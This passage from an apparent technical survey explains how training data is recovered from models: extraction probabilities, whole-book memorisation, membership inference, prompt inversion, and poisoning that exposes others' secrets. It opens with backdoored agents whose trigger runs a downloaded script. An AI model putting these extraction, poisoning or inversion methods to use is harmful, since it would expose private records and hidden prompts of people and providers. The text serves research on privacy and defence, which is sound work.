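Nobody appears to have tried any of these removal methods on agents with a backdoor from pretraining, like those of Hu and colleagues. Latent adversarial training and BEEAR would require the defender to guess that the unwanted behaviour is a command that downloads and runs a script. Planting and unlearning a second backdoor would avoid the guess, but the attacker's command is a fixed string, and Bouger and colleagues could not remove fixed-string backdoors by unlearning a different kind of backdoor.

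## How training data is recovered from a model's outputs

Someone who had no influence on a language model's training can still extract training text from it. Extraction works because the model assigns some training passages a far higher probability than it would if it had never seen them, so it outputs those passages much more often than by chance.

### Why some passages stick

The probability that a model produces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% gets 50 tokens in a row right about 0.5% of the time, and 100 tokens about 0.003% of the time. Real prose is harder to predict, because most sentences could continue in many ways. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language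 models*, measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, gave to passages from a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no 50-token passage in the novel had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

Training can enormously raise the probability that a model outputs a passage if that passage recurs in the training data, because the small changes from each update accumulate, as they do for a trigger and its payload. If the passage appears only once, updates on other text largely overwrite the change.

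In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which made memorisation a practical concern. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), measured how memorisation grows with model size, prompt length and repetition in the training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and later studies.

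Doubling the copies of a passage in the training data more than doubles how often the model generates it. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as one trained after duplicates and near-duplicates were removed. Models rarely generated passages with few copies. This protects many private records, but not a phone number that someone includes at the bottom of every email.

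Larger models memorise more of the same data, with fewer passes over it. The survey lists the reasons as an open question. A plausible reason is that a small model has to use its limited capacity for patterns that help it predict a lot of text, while a large model can also store exceptions.

Prompt length, by contrast, affects only how easily stored text can be recovered. Five common words could come from thousands of documents, so the model spreads its probability over all their continuations, whereas two hundred words usually fit only one document. A test with short prompts can therefore miss text that the model has memorised.

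### Prefixes and repeated attempts

In the standard test, the tester takes a passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first part (the prefix), and checks whether it reproduces the rest (the suffix) word for word. The prefix and suffix are often 50 tokens each. The model usually decodes greedily, always picking the most likely next token, so the test gives the same result every time.

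A single token can determine whether greedy decoding recovers a training passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the training data of Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding gets the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, but the correct 37th token is only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picks a different one and never returns to the original text. Most deployed models instead sample tokens according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same model produces the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

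Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. For a passage *z* with a prefix of *a* tokens and a suffix of *k* tokens, the chance of producing the exact suffix in one attempt is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

The tester can calculate this without sampling. Running the model once over the true passage gives its probability for each correct token, and the tester multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the suffix.

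The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*_z)ⁿ. To see the suffix at least once with probability *p*, an attacker therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

attempts. For a passage with *p*_z = 0.001 and a 90% chance of success, this is log 0.1 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,301.4, so 2,302 attempts. The average wait for such a passage is 1,000 attempts, but an attacker who stops there has only a 63% chance of having seen it. The Pythia passage, which greedy decoding misses completely, takes 14 attempts for the same 90%.

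The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability of success. This holds here because every attempt uses the same prefix and has the same target. When Hayes and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, using a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the results matched the formula. The assumption failed for the backdoored agents of Hu and colleagues, where averaging over different prompts made repeated sampling look more effective than it was.

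The formula does not account for whether the attacker can recognise the right answer. Someone who samples 2,302 continuations to find one phone number also gets about 2,300 other outputs, many of which may look just as plausible. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check such numbers by other means. They also suggest that a provider could limit how many queries each user makes, so that an attacker cannot make enough attempts.

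### Whole books in open models

Developers usually report extraction as an average over random training passages. This average is low, but Cooper and colleagues found extreme cases that it doesn't show. They tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They started a 100-token window every ten characters in each book, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that a model would generate the last 50 tokens when given the first 50.

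Researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The table shows how much of the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim* falls within passages that a model reproduces with the given probability per attempt. *Sandman Slim* is by a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta.

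| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

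Most models had memorised little of most books. Larger models did not always memorise more of a given book, since the smallest model in the table reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than the largest did. The two Llama models are close in size but memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*, so size cannot explain that gap. Their training differed, but the table can't show which training difference was responsible.

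One objection is that the tester supplies 50 tokens of the real book for every 50 the model returns. To address this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue deterministically. It produced nearly the whole book almost word for word.

To check that they were measuring memorisation, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only four passages from a book of essays, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a famous speech by Barack Obama, which were probably in its training data from other sources. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of the same book. Lengthening the prefixes from 25 to 800 tokens extracted more of the book, with diminishing returns, but never extracted some long stretches.

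The figures are probably lower bounds, because the count leaves out near-copies and passages with a probability below 0.1%. But famous novels are also unusually likely to leak, since other websites quote and copy them, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model memorises a private document that occurs once. They do show that a model can have memorised a particular document even if its average across documents is low, so a developer worried about certain records has to test those records.

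### Attackers who do not have the text

A developer can run tests that start from the training text, but most attackers don't have that text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker can extract without it. They optimised prompts using access to the models' parameters, collected 500 responses from each model and searched public pretraining datasets for matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens. In their best results, 22.2% of responses from Llama 2 70B and 16.0% from Llama 1 65B contained such a match. They also extracted text from safety-trained models after fine-tuning had weakened their safety training.

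These rates can't be compared directly with those for books, because the attacker doesn't choose what comes out and any match in the public datasets counts as a success. One published example is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which is widely reproduced. The results show that a model can emit training text to an attacker who has none of it, but they don't show that a fifth of the responses contained anything confidential.

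Private data is more exposed when a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer records. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, studied assistants that book restaurants or hotels. After each message, the assistant writes a structured summary of what the customer wants, which may include a name, a time and a phone number. Training teaches the model to write these summaries but not to reproduce the customer's own words, so the attack targets the summaries.

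The attacker in this study could see the model's token probabilities. The attack generated many candidate summaries, ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data and kept the best 100. When the attacker knew nothing about the customers, at most 67% of individual entries and 26% of complete summaries were genuine. When the attacker already knew part of a summary, these maximums rose to 100% and over 70%.

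These percentages measure how many of the attacker's top guesses were right, not how much of the training data leaked. A single entry, such as a restaurant's name, reveals little by itself. Complete summaries are more serious because they link a person to a place and a time. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training format. Each new summary repeats the earlier entries, so the model trains on the same details several times in one conversation. Training on whole conversations instead of separate turns would reduce that repetition.

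### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models, which fill in many positions in parallel, leak less training data than ordinary models in the standard test. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model from scratch on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned both for one pass over the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from an energy company.

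They prompted both models with the 100 tokens that came before an email address in each of 3,000 passages, and counted the addresses that each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts. By the formula, an address needs only about a 1 in 14,000 chance per attempt to be counted. The count was 213 for the ordinary model and 16 for the diffusion model.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the training objectives may explain part of the difference. Diffusion training hides random tokens, whereas ordinary training repeatedly has the model continue a text from its beginning, as the test does.

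The number of generation steps also affects how much a model leaks. The diffusion model leaked its 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time, but none when it filled in the whole gap at once. When the model chooses tokens simultaneously, it can't base each one on the others, so the result is less likely to match the original exactly. A developer who speeds up a diffusion model by using fewer steps therefore also makes exact extraction harder.

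Testing diffusion language models only with prefixes makes them look safer than they are, because these models can also use the text after a gap. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, for example from a court case. They fine-tuned LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, for five passes over 10,000 Enron messages and had it fill in the redacted email addresses. It got 40.5% exactly right, compared with 16.3% when given only the text before the address. Before fine-tuning, it got only 1.4% right, so nearly all the correct answers came from the training data rather than guessing.

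After the same fine-tuning, the ordinary model Llama 2 7B produced 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone. The share rose to 49.9% when the attacker sampled 16 candidates and used the following text to choose among them. The ordinary model therefore still leaked more email addresses in its worst case. Redacting a document gives limited protection once someone has trained a model on the original and attackers can query that model.

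Wang and Asokan also trained the Enron version of LLaDA further on general instructions. The model then reproduced fewer email addresses, but its recall of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three of four tests. Like clean fine-tuning for backdoors, ordinary post-training is an unreliable way to remove memorised data.

### Deciding whether a record was in the data

The simplest membership inference test guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This works badly when some records are much easier to predict than others, since a cliché has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

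The more training lowers the loss on a document, the easier it is for an attacker to tell that the document was in the training data. Suppose the losses on unseen documents follow a bell curve with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 1% of unseen documents as training data can flag every document with a loss below about 1.84. If training lowers the loss on each training document by only 0.01, the attacker identifies 1.1% of them, which is barely better than guessing. If training lowers the loss by 1.0, the attacker identifies 37%.

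Large pretraining runs resemble the first case. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Duan and coauthors that found membership inference attacks often ineffective against large pretrained models. The datasets are huge and the model passes over them only a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Some earlier successes also came from flawed tests. If the unseen documents come from a different source or period than the training documents, an attack can score well by telling the two kinds of text apart, without detecting any effect of training.

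Fine-tuning is closer to the second case, because it usually makes several passes over a small dataset. The attack by Ilić and colleagues compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, which cancels out much of the difference in how hard texts are to predict. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. When the top prediction is right, both models have often given the correct token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. When it is wrong but fine-tuning has still made the correct token more likely, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

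Let *δ*ₜ be the change in the log-probability of the correct token at position *t*, and let ℰ be the set of positions with a wrong guess. The attack calculates

$$\mathrm{EZ}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}}\max(-\delta_t,0)},$$

which is the sum of all the rises divided by the sum of all the falls. A record with changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 scores 3, and one with changes of +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 scores 0.5. The attacker guesses that records with high scores were in the fine-tuning data.

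Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 texts from the fine-tuning data and 10,000 others, each 128 tokens long. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned for three passes over Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier method identified 17.5%. With the false positive rate limited to 0.1%, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%.

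The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows the share of training texts that the attack identified in a set of news articles, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
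| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA is not a reliable defence, however. On a different set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of the training texts in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA. The table also shows that the protection weakens as models grow.

Even a strong attack can produce mostly false positives when someone searches a large collection. Suppose that 1,000 of a million records were in the training data. An attack with a 66.3% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 663 records and wrongly flag 9,990, or about 15 for every correct one. The attack works much better on a short list of likely candidates. The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities and the original public model, so a provider can block this version of the attack by returning only text.

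### Recovering a hidden prompt

Token probabilities also help attackers with prompt inversion, which recovers a hidden prompt rather than training data. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced PILS, a method that trains a second model to reconstruct prompts from the target's probabilities over many generated tokens. Earlier methods had used the probabilities for one token or the text alone. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered 60% of coding prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier trained method. On general chat prompts, it recovered only 13%.

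A hidden prompt is easier to recover than most training text because it influences every token of the answer. A training document influences the answer only through its effect on the model's parameters, which is tiny for most documents. Withholding token probabilities blocks PILS but does not remove memorised text from the model.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add data to a training set can make the model reveal more about records that other people contributed, as *Truth Serum* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed. Panda and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to personal information in language models. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues poisoned the pretrained model instead, so that when a victim fine-tunes it on private data, an attacker can more easily identify that data by membership inference.

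Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, aim at a secret that the attacker has never seen, such as a person's social security number in a company's fine-tuning data. The attacker knows the wording around the number, including the person's name. The poison consists of decoys with the same wording and random numbers. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also controls the loss function and makes training raise the loss on the decoys:

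$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{\text{clean}}L(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\text{decoys}}L(s'_j\mid x;\theta)$$

Here *x* is the wording before the secret, *s*′ⱼ is a decoy number and *α* sets the strength of the poison. The victim's record is among the clean data, so training on it makes the true number more likely, while training on the decoys makes other numbers less likely. The model has to memorise the true number as an exception, because learning what such numbers look like in general can't produce both effects.

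In GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, 100 decoys raised the probability of one secret number from 0.07 to 0.92. The team then targeted 100 secrets at once in nine models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning raised the share of secrets with a probability above 50% from at most 1% to at least 99% in every model, while scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

Few attackers control a victim's loss function, but some might in federated learning, where several parties each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. When one of ten parties was malicious, between 83% and 100% of the other parties' secrets passed the same 50% mark. In a test on GPT-2 Small, a defence that compares the directions of the parties' updates excluded the malicious party without rejecting any honest ones. Two other defences failed to exclude it.

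In the weaker version, the attacker only contributes data. The attacker puts extra tokens in front of each decoy so that ordinary training on it has roughly the effect of raising its loss. To find these tokens, the attacker uses a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's and applies gradient matching, a technique Geiping and colleagues studied for images. The share of secrets above 50% then ranged from 54% in the smallest model to between 98% and 100% in the three Llama models. The team fine-tuned the Llama models with LoRA, which evidently did not protect them from deliberate poisoning.

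The test conditions favour the attacker. Training made 20 passes over the data, so each secret appeared 20 times. The team recommends 100 decoys per secret, or 10,000 for all the secrets together, and the clean data for the Llama models had only about 51,000 examples. That is a far larger share of poison than an outsider could hope to get into most datasets. The attacker also has to choose the right number of decoys, since 50 hardly worked on GPT-2 Small and 500 weakened the attack.

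The paper concludes that the attack gets around differential privacy. Differentially private training usually limits how far each example can move the parameters and adds random noise. A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee, and an infinite ε means none. Al Mamun and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small this way at six noise levels, using one secret and the stronger version of the attack. The model never produced the secret under greedy decoding.

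They then tried to find the secret in another way, by ranking candidate numbers. For each candidate *s*, they compared its loss with the average loss of slightly altered versions:

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{\overline{L}(\text{altered versions of }s)-L(s)}{L(s)}$$

A memorised number should score high, because changing a digit sharply increases the loss. The table shows the results for the poisoned model. Its fourth column gives the number of standard deviations between the secret's score and the average decoy score.

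| Noise level | ε | Validation loss | Secret's score relative to decoys | Secret's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The attack ranked the secret first only when ε was infinite, which provides no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the strongest setting, the secret scored below the average decoy. It could still rank in the top 100 only if the list of candidates was short or a few decoys had extreme scores. A real attacker who knew nothing about a nine-digit number would have up to a billion candidates to rank. The paper gives no value for δ, the other parameter that a privacy guarantee of this kind usually needs.

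The experiment does suggest, more narrowly, that a developer who adds a little noise and calls the training private without calculating ε could leave such a secret exposed. Every setting with a finite ε left the model with a validation loss of at least 3.76, compared with 0.68 for an unpoisoned model at the lowest noise level. The only setting that kept the loss close to 0.68 added too little noise to give any guarantee, and the secret stood out clearly there.

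## Why robustness training can expose more training data

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it often helps attackers learn about the training data. Researchers have found this for both membership inference and model inversion, and the two effects have different causes.

### Stability that marks the training data

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on classifiers protected by six defences against altered inputs. Three are forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues. The other three calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to the input could cause, and train the network to lower that limit.

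Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore report the attacker's advantage over guessing:

$$\text{advantage}=2\times(\text{accuracy}-0.5)$$

It is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. The table compares ordinary training with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and gives the result of the more successful attack on each network.

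| Training data | Network | Advantage, ordinary training | Advantage, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yale Face (38 people) | Small convolutional network | 11.70% | 37.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional network | 14.24% | 28.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 14.86% | 51.34% |
| Phone motion sensors | Three-layer network | 10.72% | 20.26% |

One of the upper-limit defences produced the largest increase, raising the advantage on Yale Face to 52.10%, about 4.5 times the figure for ordinary training. All the tests here use images except the one on sensor data.

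The explanation is that adversarial training lowers the loss in a small region around every training image, and this stability carries over poorly to new images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96.08% of training images after an attacker had altered them, but only 46.61% of altered test images. An attacker can therefore alter a record and guess "member" if the network still gets it right. This guess would be correct for

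$$\frac{96.08\%+(100\%-46.61\%)}{2}\approx 74.7\%$$

of records. The best attack in the table used the network's confidence instead of a simple right or wrong, and reached 75.67%, so the gap in stability accounts for nearly all of its success. On the ordinary network, which classified 100% of unaltered training images and 95.01% of unaltered test images correctly, the same kind of guess would be right only 52.5% of the time.

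Other results support this explanation. When Song and colleagues raised the permitted change per pixel from 2/255 to 8/255, the attack's accuracy rose from 66.54% to 75.67%. They also removed training images, ten at a time, and retrained the networks. The adversarially trained network's confidence on the removed images changed more than the ordinary network's, so each image had influenced the adversarially trained network more.

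The upper-limit defences on Fashion-MNIST were an exception. Attacks on those networks were at most 52.67% accurate, compared with 57.12% for the ordinary network. But the defended networks classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, so they hadn't fitted the data well enough to reveal much about it. When the team trained a network with one of these defences on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%.

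Leakage therefore seems to come from robustness that fails to generalise, and developers can partly fix this. Song and colleagues added a penalty that made the Yale Face network treat altered and unaltered images more alike. The network's accuracy on altered test images rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, while the attack's accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. The attack was still well above the 55.85% accuracy it reached with ordinary training, and the team left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

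### Inversion produces recognisable images

Robustness training also makes model inversion easier, but for a different reason. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with full access to their parameters, starting from a plain grey image, much as Fredrikson and colleagues had attacked face-recognition networks. An ordinarily trained wide ResNet classified the image as a bird within three steps, though it did not look like one. When the network was adversarially trained, the attack took 1,136 steps and produced a recognisable bird.

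The ordinary network relies partly on faint, brittle patterns that researchers usually call non-robust features. Weng and colleagues used these features to explain why adversarial training can strengthen backdoors. People can't see them, but they help to predict the label on new images too. Robust features, such as the shape of a wing, are visible.

Suppose the score for "bird" is *s* + 20*n*, where *s* measures a visible shape and *n* measures a faint pattern. A gradient step then changes the pattern 20 times as much as the shape, so the attacker quickly gets a high score but a meaningless image. If adversarial training reduces the weight on *n* to zero, the attacker can raise the score only by making the shape appear in the image.

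The evidence that adversarial training exposes particular training images is weaker. The average pixel distance from a reconstruction to its nearest training image was 97.1 for the ordinary network and 82.4 for the adversarially trained one. However, Mejia and colleagues trained only one network of each kind and used the attacked network to choose the nearest image. The reconstructions mostly showed what the images in a class had in common. For example, planes appeared against blue sky, but the varied backgrounds of the dog photographs were missing.

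### Inversion without memorisation

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) examined the same effect with much stronger attacks. The main experiments used ResNet-152, a network with about 60 million parameters, trained to recognise 530 celebrities. The attacker has the network's parameters and a separate image generator trained on other people's faces, and searches for a generated face that the network confidently identifies as the target person. A reconstruction succeeds if another classifier's top prediction is the target person. Without a defence, 88.2% succeeded.

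Several defences assume that a network leaks its training images because its internal layers depend too closely on them. Torp and colleagues tested this idea in three ways. They first measured the dependence with a standard statistic that one of the defences, BiDO, penalises. At its usual settings, BiDO didn't lower the statistic, though it reduced the share of reconstructions that succeeded to 78.0%. With other settings, the statistic fell from about 72 to below 10 in three of the four layers they measured, but 81.5% of reconstructions still succeeded.

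They then shuffled the labels on the photographs, so that the network could fit them only by memorising each photograph's label. It learned 99.6% of the training labels and got 0.1% right on new photographs. The inversion attack failed. As measured by a face-recognition network, the average distance between a reconstruction and the closest training photograph with the same label rose from 0.77 to 1.25.

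This shows that memorisation is not enough for this kind of inversion to work. Each shuffled label covered photographs of many people, so the attack had no typical face to find. Memorisation would still be a privacy risk, because the same network would have almost no protection against membership inference. Someone who had a photograph and its shuffled label could check whether the network gave that label, which it would almost never do for a pair outside the training data.

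In the third experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs. With a stronger attack, the figures were 86.0% and 88.6%. Some theoretical guarantees would count the deleted pixels as perfectly private because they assume an attacker with no outside knowledge of what the images look like, but the face generator provides that knowledge.

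However, the deletion removed less information than it seems to. About 1,100 of each photograph's 224 × 224 pixels remained, roughly as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail, and the team chose them so that the network could still tell people apart. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill in a face from limited information, but the network still got that information from the training data.

### Trading robustness for privacy

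Torp and colleagues argue that the successful defences work by pushing networks towards non-robust features. To test this, they measured accuracy on slightly altered photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 on the celebrity photographs, with alterations of at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about an eighth of a step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs | Successful reconstructions |
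| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID, which restricts the information passed to the last layer | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers on private data | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Regressions across 18 networks predicted reconstruction success from accuracy on unaltered photographs and on photographs with three sizes of alteration. They accounted for nearly all the variation in reconstruction success (*R*² of 0.93 to 0.95). Once the regressions included accuracy on altered photographs, accuracy on unaltered ones added little to the prediction.

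An *R*² this high is weaker evidence when there are four predictors and only 18 networks. All three alterations were also smaller than one brightness level. At the usual limit of 8/255, every network scored 0%, including those without a defence. The defences therefore reduced a kind of robustness that the ordinary networks barely had in practice.

To go beyond correlation, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Their "anti-adversarial training" minimises

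$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[L(x,\,y;\,\theta)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,\,y';\,\theta)\Bigr],\qquad y'\ne y.$$

The first term is ordinary training. For the second, the algorithm takes a photograph of one person, finds a tiny change *δ* that makes the network identify the person as someone else, and trains the network to give that second person's name. The visible face is still the first person's, so the network can give the second person's name only by relying on the faint pattern in *δ*. *λ* sets the weight of the second term.

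The team trained ten networks and randomly chose five to receive the extra term. Reconstruction success fell from 84% to 6.5%. The version used in the main comparisons kept 93.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but a change of about 1/400 of one brightness level reduced its accuracy to 11.9%, while the ordinary network was unaffected.

The random assignment shows that the extra term caused the drop in reconstruction, but not whether the network contains less information about people's faces or only misdirects the attacker's gradient search, as the ordinary networks of Mejia and colleagues did. The team tested the defence against three existing attacks, none designed to defeat it.

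A follow-up, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), makes this concern more serious. Torp and colleagues had found that the trade-off did not hold for defences that mainly obstruct the attacker's gradients. One such defence had reduced reconstruction to 16.0% while the network still classified 76.9% of the slightly altered photographs correctly. When the follow-up adapted the attacks to the defences, robustness predicted leakage much better, even for these exceptions. It concludes that earlier tests had substantially underestimated how much the defended networks leak. This is evidence for a more general trade-off and a reason to distrust low reconstruction rates from attacks that ignore the defence.

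### Cases where both improve

No one has proved that robustness must reduce privacy, and some experiments have achieved both. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) took image networks pretrained on public data and trained them on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy at ε = 2. In one test that changed each pixel by up to 4/255, the private model kept 69% accuracy, 16 percentage points more than the non-private model.

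That advantage depends heavily on the training settings. In another of their tests, with changes of up to 2/255, varying only the learning rate moved the private model's accuracy on altered images between 27.0% and 81.0%, with the same privacy guarantee. The non-private model reached 79.6% at its best learning rate, so the two were nearly equal when each was tuned for robustness. The private model was less accurate on unaltered images at that point, at 89.5% compared with 94.3%.

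Bu and Zhang's results show that private training need not make a model fragile. They don't contradict the finding that adversarial training leaks training data, because Bu and Zhang mostly didn't use adversarial training. Their privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the public images used for pretraining.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, tried to reduce the leakage of adversarial training itself, using ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. They first added differential privacy, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.34% to 38.64%. They attribute much of the damage to differential privacy limiting the influence of every example, including typical ones that carry little risk. To identify the risky examples, they use a memorisation score:

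$$\text{mem}(x,y)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained with }x]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained without }x].$$

An ordinary photograph of a cat has a memorisation score near zero, because the network can learn to classify it from the other cat photographs. An unusual one can score close to 1. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models need to memorise some rare but valid examples to handle similar cases later, so removing all memorisation would make them worse at those cases.

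Calculating the score exactly would require retraining the network without each example in turn. Luo and Li instead use the loss, which tends to be higher for unusual examples, and penalise its variance within each training batch. With the penalty, a strong membership inference attack identified 12.39% of the CIFAR-10 training images at a 0.1% false positive rate, down from 20.29%. Accuracy on altered images fell only from 35.96% to 35.03%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty helped much less, reducing the share of training images identified from 67.23% to 64.65%.

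The penalty probably doesn't work in the way Luo and Li describe. They say that it keeps the network from fitting high-loss examples. But if ℓᵢ is the loss on one of *N* examples in a batch, ℓ̄ the average loss and *λ* the strength of the penalty, the derivative of the combined objective is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \ell_i}\Bigl[\bar\ell+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j}(\ell_j-\bar\ell)^2\Bigr]=\frac{1+2\lambda(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{N}.$$

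Training with the penalty pushes losses down harder on examples with above-average loss than on examples the network has already learned well. A likelier explanation for the privacy gain is that the penalty keeps losses on the training data from becoming unusually low, since membership inference uses unusually low losses to identify training examples.

### What carries over to language models

Torp and colleagues leave open whether their trade-off extends to language models. Their inversion results are unlikely to carry over directly, because their attack uses the network's gradients to search through images and recover the typical appearance of a class. Extraction from a language model recovers an exact passage and often needs no gradient search. Non-robust features would interfere with a gradient search, but they would not stop the model from continuing a memorised passage.

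The experiment with shuffled labels is even less informative about extraction, because its classifier had memorised its training data but could output only names. A language model can output the memorised text itself. Torp and colleagues suggest that the guarantees that their deleted-pixel experiment undermined may work better against attacks that seek exact records, such as extraction from generative models.

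The membership inference results are more likely to carry over because language models also have the gap between training data and new data that these results depend on. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that a membership detector trained on transformers, the standard design for language models, also worked on fine-tuned models with quite different designs. It attributes the signal to the usual next-token loss, which many forms of adversarial training keep. If each adversarial example also gives the model another chance to learn the same record, the gap between training data and new data could grow.

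The records at risk would be the ones used in the adversarial training. For a safety-trained assistant, these are mostly harmful requests and refusals, which may not be confidential. The risk would be more serious for a company that ran adversarial training on customer conversations. More successful membership inference wouldn't necessarily mean more extraction, however. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that even a limit on membership inference doesn't by itself stop a model from producing a memorised string, since the model may produce it for reasons unrelated to the private copy.

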